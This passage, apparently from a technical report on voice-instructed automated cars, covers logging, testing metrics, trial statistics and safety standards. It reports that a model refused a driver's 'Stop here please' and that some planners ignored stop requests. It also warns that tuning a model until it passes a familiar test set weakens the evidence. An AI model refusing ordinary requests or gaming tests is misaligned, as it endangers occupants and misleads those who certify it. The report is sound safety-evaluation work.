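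But the rule gives the maker too little reason to prevent foreseeable inattention, which tends to grow with months of use. We think it is fairer to divide the damages, as the Benavides jury did. The driver would pay for what an attentive person could have seen and stopped, and the maker for what only the car could have detected. For driverless cars, the company should pay in full because it alone can refuse the request. Companies will probably accept fewer requests as a result, which may be one reason Waymo lets riders ask for so little.

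### What the car must record

None of these divisions of blame will work if nobody can reconstruct what happened. For a spoken overtake, the car should record the following:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| A sound clip of the request, with the transcript | Whether the person said "overtake" or "don't overtake", and who spoke |
| The car's interpretation, and any confirmation | Whether the car chose the right truck and the right maneuver |
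| Acceptance, delay or refusal, with the measured gap and speeds | Whether the car should have started |
| What triggered the lane change | Whether the driver or the system initiated it |
| Each steering, pedal and voice input, with its exact time | Whether anyone tried to stop the maneuver |
| The driver's gaze, and any warnings | Whether the driver was watching |
| The software version, and which feature was on | Which rules applied |

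Existing requirements cover only part of this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal under which cars approved to Regulation 185 would have to save camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. If the car waited 25 seconds for a gap, the request came before that window. The car should therefore save the sound of a request and its interpretation of it whenever it accepts or refuses one, and keep both until well after the maneuver ends.

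The log also has to record the driver's first input separately from the moment the system switched off. A driver who brakes at the last instant may disengage the automation just before impact, and a record showing only "system off" would make the crash look like manual driving. Regulation 171 addresses this by requiring makers to report serious crashes if the system was on at any time in the last five seconds. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, as amended in 2025, uses a 30-second window, which is safer for a maneuver that began well before the collision.

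Recording the reason for a decision is harder if a single network does all the driving. In October 2026, Japan warned the UN working group on automated driving that investigators can see little of how such systems reach decisions, and that the systems' behavior is hard to reproduce after an accident (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Since the model's own explanation isn't reliable evidence, investigators would need the stored sensor data and the exact software version to rerun the scene with and without the spoken request.

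Who can get the records matters as much as what they contain, because the maker usually holds the evidence against itself. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it didn't have key data from the crash, and an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. The UK Act would let the government require companies to share information with public authorities and insurers, if the rules state the purpose. Sound recorded inside the car should also be used only for a stated purpose. A few seconds around each driving request are enough to decide who ordered an overtake, so earlier conversation can be deleted.

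## Testing the division of control before release

A finished design can fail because the software misreads a request, the car carries it out badly, or the person stops watching the road. No single test can reveal all of these failures, so engineers need to run several, starting with cheap ones in which nobody can get hurt. The UN's validation method similarly combines audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic, according to DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French government document.

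| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | Whether the software interprets thousands of requests correctly | What happens after the car acts |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the car completes maneuvers safely, even in dangerous traffic | How real sensors and real people behave |
| Driving simulator with people | Whether people notice a mistake and correct it in time | How they behave in real danger, or after months of use |
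| Closed track | Whether the microphone, brakes and data connection work together | How the car copes with ordinary traffic and rare events |
| Supervised road use | What people really ask for, and how their habits change | How often the car would crash without a supervisor |

A failure at any stage should become a new test case for the earlier stages.

The recordings should include speech from moving cars as well as transcripts. Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 commands into a laptop with a noise-canceling microphone, and in one run the software transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event" as a sentence in Welsh. (The language model still chose the right action.)

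A closed-loop simulation must keep traffic moving while the language model works. In the merging test of Jev-AD, the simulator paused for every decision, so taking longer did not hurt a model's results. OpenAI's GPT-6-luna collided in 0.6% of runs, compared with 2.4% for Jev, but it took 2.2 seconds per decision. At 25 meters per second, a real car would travel 55 meters in that time. Liu and colleagues' latency test, which deliberately delayed the language model, is a better guide to how a slow model would perform.

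UN News (2026) reports that the UN's new rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria. Testers can check a simulator by repeating some track maneuvers in it and comparing the results.

Teams should use the track to test what happens when the car loses its connection to the language model. Talk2Drive reached its model over a 4G cellular link, so a team testing such a car should cut the link just after someone asks for a lane change.

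When a supervisor intervenes on the road, engineers can't see what would have happened otherwise, so they should rerun each takeover in simulation without the intervention. A driverless taxi needs a trained safety driver during road testing. Removing that driver is a further step, because passengers may ask for different things once they are alone.

### Seven measures to report together

| Measure | What to report | How it can look better than it is |
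|---|---|---|
| Intent achieved | Share of acceptable requests that had the result the person wanted | The car would have done the same thing anyway |
| Unsafe requests blocked | Share of dangerous requests the car refused or held | The car refuses almost everything |
| Safe requests wrongly refused | Share of acceptable requests it never carried out | The car accepts almost everything |
| Collisions and near misses | Collisions, and encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds | The car barely moves |
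| Time from request to effect | Median, 99th percentile and worst case, from the first word | The car acts before it has checked the traffic |
| Takeovers | Number per request and per hour, and how many were necessary | The driver has stopped watching |
| Driver attention | Time with eyes on the road, and long glances away | The driver looks ahead without noticing much |

In a driverless taxi, the last two don't apply. The company should instead count stop-button presses, calls for help and requests that passengers had to repeat.

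A good score on one measure can be nearly useless for judging a planner. In Cui and colleagues' highway simulator, Llama 2 with no examples scored 92.8 out of 100 for time to collision, close to a human driver's 93.4. But it completed only a fifth of its tasks, and a simple car-following program that ignored every instruction got the same scores on both measures. With three examples, Llama 2 completed about three times as many tasks but drove closer to other cars, and its time-to-collision score fell to 68.3. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since the same examples improved both scores for GPT-4.

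The time-to-collision scores are hard to interpret. Under the published formula, a run that comes within half a second of a collision still scores 98 points. That doesn't fit the averages near 70, because the runs almost never ended in a crash. A count of near misses would be clearer.

A planner can also have a low collision rate and still ignore instructions. When Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same predictions as Jev, it collided in 2.2% of runs, about as rarely as Jev. But it mostly ignored requests to stop, and its average speed after such a request was 20.1 meters per second, compared with 4.0 for Jev. When Liu and colleagues restricted their system to its braking planner, it got the best time-to-collision score of any version (0.97) but carried out only 12% of instructions.

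A model that responds quickly on average can still have rare but dangerous delays. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest of the four models that Feakins and colleagues tested, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to command, but its slowest response took 4.6 seconds. A car on a highway would travel 138 meters in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's slowest response took 105 seconds. Current models may be faster, but a test should still report the slowest responses.

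Combining all the test results into one score would let a smooth ride make up for a near miss. It's better to set a minimum for each safety measure, reject any design that misses any minimum, and only then compare how well the remaining designs follow instructions.

### How many clean trials are enough?

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

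*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Jev blocked all 23 unsafe commands in the test, but its true rate of missing unsafe commands could still be as high as 12%. It also allowed all 105 safe commands, though its true rate of wrongly blocking safe commands could be as high as 2.8%.

If a fleet receives 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous, Jev's results are consistent both with making no errors and with accepting 12 dangerous requests and blocking about 2,800 ordinary ones every day.

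| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The team has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps testing until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The trials also have to be independent, and commands often aren't. Suppose a team tests 300 unsafe commands made from 30 ideas, each worded ten ways. If the correlation between wordings of the same idea is 0.5, the effective number of trials is roughly

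300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 55

The highest plausible failure rate is then about 5%, not 1%. New test ideas are much more useful than new wordings, and the best source of ideas is people trying to trick the car.

Test runs that share a traffic scene are also not independent. Nine of Jev-AD's 12 collisions in the merging test happened in three of the 50 scenes. Qu and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenes, which gave a 95% interval of 0.6% to 4.8% for the collision rate. Treating the 500 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 1.2% to 4.2%, which is too narrow.

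### Why a merging test doesn't give a crash rate

Converting the 2.4% into crashes per mile doesn't predict anything about real roads. For a commuter who merges once every 20 miles, the calculation would give one Jev-AD crash every 830 miles, which would be a terrible record.

Every test run puts the automated cars into merging traffic, but many real merges involve no other car. The result also depends heavily on which scenes the team happened to generate. Without the three worst scenes, there would have been 3 collisions in 470 runs, or 0.6%.

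The two rates also measure different events. A simulator counts any contact between vehicles, while road statistics usually include only crashes that someone reported or that caused an injury. The simulator's errors can also make driving either easier or harder than on a real road. The car knows every vehicle's position perfectly, which makes driving easier, but simulated drivers may fail to make room where a person would.

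Comparing the software with people in the same scenes is fairer than comparing it with national crash figures. Cui and colleagues had a licensed driver use a keyboard in their simulator. The driver completed 98.0% of tasks and scored 84.6 overall, while the best language model scored 64.0. One person at a keyboard is a weak benchmark, but it's still more informative than the national figures.

A company can establish a crash rate per mile only by driving the car. To show with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once per million miles, the company needs about 3 million miles without a crash. Twenty test cars each driving 200 miles a day would take about two years to cover that distance. If a supervisor prevented some crashes during those miles, the result would show only that the car and supervisor were safe together.

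### What a simulated person leaves out

Test scripts usually contain complete sentences from someone who knows what they want, but a real passenger might say "take the next... no, sorry, the one after". Software that acts at the first pause would start to take the wrong turning, while software that waits until the passenger has finished might miss both.

People also change their minds because of what the car does. Qu and colleagues tested new commands during a drive, and the car always responded, after a median of one second. But a script sends the second command at a planned moment, whatever the car is doing. A real passenger may ask to hurry, feel the car accelerate, and shout "not that fast" as it begins to change lanes.

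A simulated person doesn't become complacent or forget how the system works, either. SAFe-Copilot's mock driver followed a script, so it could not become less careful when the car performed well. Talk2Drive sends a request to its language model only after it detects the keyword "command". A trained participant will remember to say it, but a frightened driver will probably just shout "stop", and the request won't reach the model.

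Bad instructions from real passengers are also more varied than those in a test script. A script might include "ram into the car next to us", which is easy to recognize. A real passenger is more likely to confidently give the wrong directions, or to say the road is clear after looking the wrong way.

Language models can help by generating many hesitations, corrections and false claims, but they can't show how often real people do these things or how someone would react to a particular mistake by the car. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, similarly says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a car's ability to perform a driving task doesn't show that an everyday driver will know how to use the system safely.

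### A study with real drivers

The most useful missing study would compare drivers who instruct an automated car by voice with drivers who only supervise it. It should randomly assign people to three groups, all using the same car with the same driving software:

- The first group supervises and can take over, but can't request maneuvers.
- The second requests maneuvers with the turn signal and buttons.
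- The third requests the same maneuvers by voice.

The second group, which uses buttons, is necessary because delegating maneuvers, rather than speech, might cause any loss of attention. If the button and voice groups become equally inattentive, redesigning the voice assistant won't help much.

Participants should use the car for at least two months, since attention can change with experience, and visit a driving simulator at the start and end of that period. During the last visit, the simulated car announces a lane change and moves toward a motorcycle beside it, and only the driver can prevent a collision. In the voice group, the car has just confirmed the driver's request in a reassuring sentence.

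Each participant should face this surprise only once, because they will be on guard afterward. For the same reason, the study shouldn't rehearse takeovers. Cockram and colleagues included three planned takeover requests in the first half hour of their trial. That suited a study of a car that warns its driver, but here it would put participants on guard before the surprise.

The main outcome would be whether the driver prevents the collision. If 15% of one group and 30% of another crashed, the study would need about 118 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 354 across three groups. Correcting for several comparisons would raise the number. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) calculated that its two simulator studies of takeover requests needed about 34 and 20 people. A smaller study could still measure how quickly drivers respond, but it probably couldn't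 show whether one group crashes more often than another.

The researchers should also record where drivers look before each maneuver, how close the car comes to other cars, how often drivers take over, and which requests they reword or abandon. They could ask about trust during the drive, as *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) did, and compare the answers with how the drivers behave. A driver who reports high trust and stops checking the mirror is overtrusting the car, which questionnaires alone can't show. In *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025), 45 drivers rated their trust before and after seeing a language model's answers to driving scenarios, but nobody's safety depended on those answers.

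The drivers in the Talk2Drive trials were about 27 years old on average. A car for the public also needs tests with older drivers, people with strong accents and people who dislike talking to machines.

Passengers need a separate study, on a track with a remote operator who can stop the car. Half would have only a stop button, and the other half would also have voice control. The researchers would measure how long it takes to stop the car, whether passengers got what they wanted, and whether they could tell if the car had accepted a request. The questionnaire in *When2Talk* would be a good addition because it asks whether the car's messages helped passengers understand an event or interrupted them unnecessarily.

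### What the safety standards require

Test results become part of a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Four standards cover most of what a safety case for a language-model planner has to address.

| Standard | What it requires | Difficulty for a language-model planner |
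|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Control of hazards caused by faulty electronics or software | A model can misunderstand a request without any fault |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Control of hazards in a system that works as built but isn't good enough | Nobody can list every possible request |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Evidence that the AI parts of the vehicle are safe | The model may run outside the vehicle |
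| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | A complete safety case for a vehicle that nobody supervises | It sets no pass mark |

Suppose a passenger says "don't pull over here" but the taxi pulls over into a bicycle lane. ISO 26262 applies if a damaged memory chip lost the word "don't", while ISO 21448 applies if nothing malfunctioned but the speech recognition wasn't good enough for a noisy street. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety evidence for the speech and language models, and UL 4600 covers the argument that the whole taxi is safe.

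Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazard by its severity, how often the relevant driving situation arises, and how well people could control the hazard (summarized in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). The ratings determine an integrity level, from A to the strictest, D. If a fault could make the car swerve into the next lane on a busy freeway, the hazard might get level C in a supervised car, because most drivers could correct the swerve, but it would get level D in a driverless taxi.

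ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Telling the car "Hurry, the light's only just turned red" is probably foreseeable misuse, while telling it "ram into that car" looks like deliberate abuse. The scope of UL 4600, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, also includes foreseeable abuse. The broader scope is better for a car that accepts any sentence, because some passengers will test its limits.

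UL 4600 applies to the automated modes of a vehicle, so it is little help with a car that relies on a supervising driver. It requires an independent assessor, but that person may work for the same company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. UL explains that the standard also doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. The UN's new rules likewise rely more on the safety case and on monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This flexibility makes sense for a new technology, but it lets a company choose the measures that make its vehicle look best, so assessors should insist on seeing all seven measures together.

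ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers a vehicle's interactions with outside AI but not the development of that AI. A carmaker that rents a cloud-based language model must therefore show that its car is safe, although the carmaker doesn't control how the developer trained the model and may not know.

### Safety cases for cars that take instructions

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose that a safety case for an instruction-following car must support the claims that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Their method extends the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a reasonable instruction. They work through nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and stopping at an intersection, because the same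 instruction can be safe in one and dangerous in another.

Making acceptance part of the safety case is an improvement, since a car that refuses everything could otherwise pass. But Yu and colleagues treat safe events as non-hazardous and don't rate their risk, even though failing to follow a safe instruction can be very hazardous. In one test by Feakins and colleagues, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with the request.

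Yu and colleagues applied their method to SimLingo and produced a safety case whose top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe in the CARLA simulator. But when Xie and colleagues tested SimLingo in CARLA, it often collided even when told to put safety first. The safety case's structure is useful, but the evidence doesn't support the top claim.

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, were more critical of their own example. They tried to build a safety argument for Talk2Drive around one hazard, delayed steering, which could happen if the model was slow or didn't do what the driver intended. They concluded that the argument was incomplete for both causes. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests methods such as adversarial testing and written instructions about values, but it has only a few short sections on keeping a model in line with human intentions. The researchers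 acknowledge that thirty commands can't show how often failures happen, but one refusal to stop shows that the argument has a gap.

### When the model or its memory changes

A safety case applies to the system that the engineers tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that can invalidate it, including a retrained or replaced model, learning during use, new kinds of users and new rules about who has authority. Small changes may need only targeted tests, while a change in core behavior or physical authority may require re-evaluating the whole system. Letting Grok change lanes when it could previously only set a destination would clearly be a change in physical authority.

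A cloud model can change without any action by the carmaker. Jev runs on its developer's servers, and Qu and colleagues warn that its behavior may differ between versions. The carmaker should insist on a fixed version and test any replacement before cars use it. UN Regulation 156 has covered vehicle software updates since 2021, and *Governable Individuals* (2026) cites it in a discussion of robots that keep learning.

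After an update, engineers can run the old and new models on the same 3,000 requests and examine every decision that differs. They should run each request several times, because some models answer the same request differently. They also need new requests for each update. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes a familiar set, passing that set is weak evidence of how the model will handle other requests.

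User memory is harder to test because it makes the car behave differently for each person. Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive without its memory, so their results don't cover a car that has learned from its driver for a year.

If the memory can only adjust a few numbers within fixed limits, engineers can test the extremes. Six settings, each at its minimum or maximum, give 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations. Running 299 trials of each would take 19,136 simulated drives, which is feasible. These tests could miss a problem in the middle of the range, so engineers should also test a sample of real profiles. Talk2Drive's memory is free text, which has no minimum or maximum to test, and this is a strong reason to store preferences as numbers.

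Monitoring has to continue after release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that the safety argument must stay valid while cars are in use, and that data from the road should trigger revisions. For example, if drivers took over within ten seconds of a spoken request twice as often after an update, the company could turn off spoken lane-change requests that day and keep "slow down" and "stop" working while it investigated.
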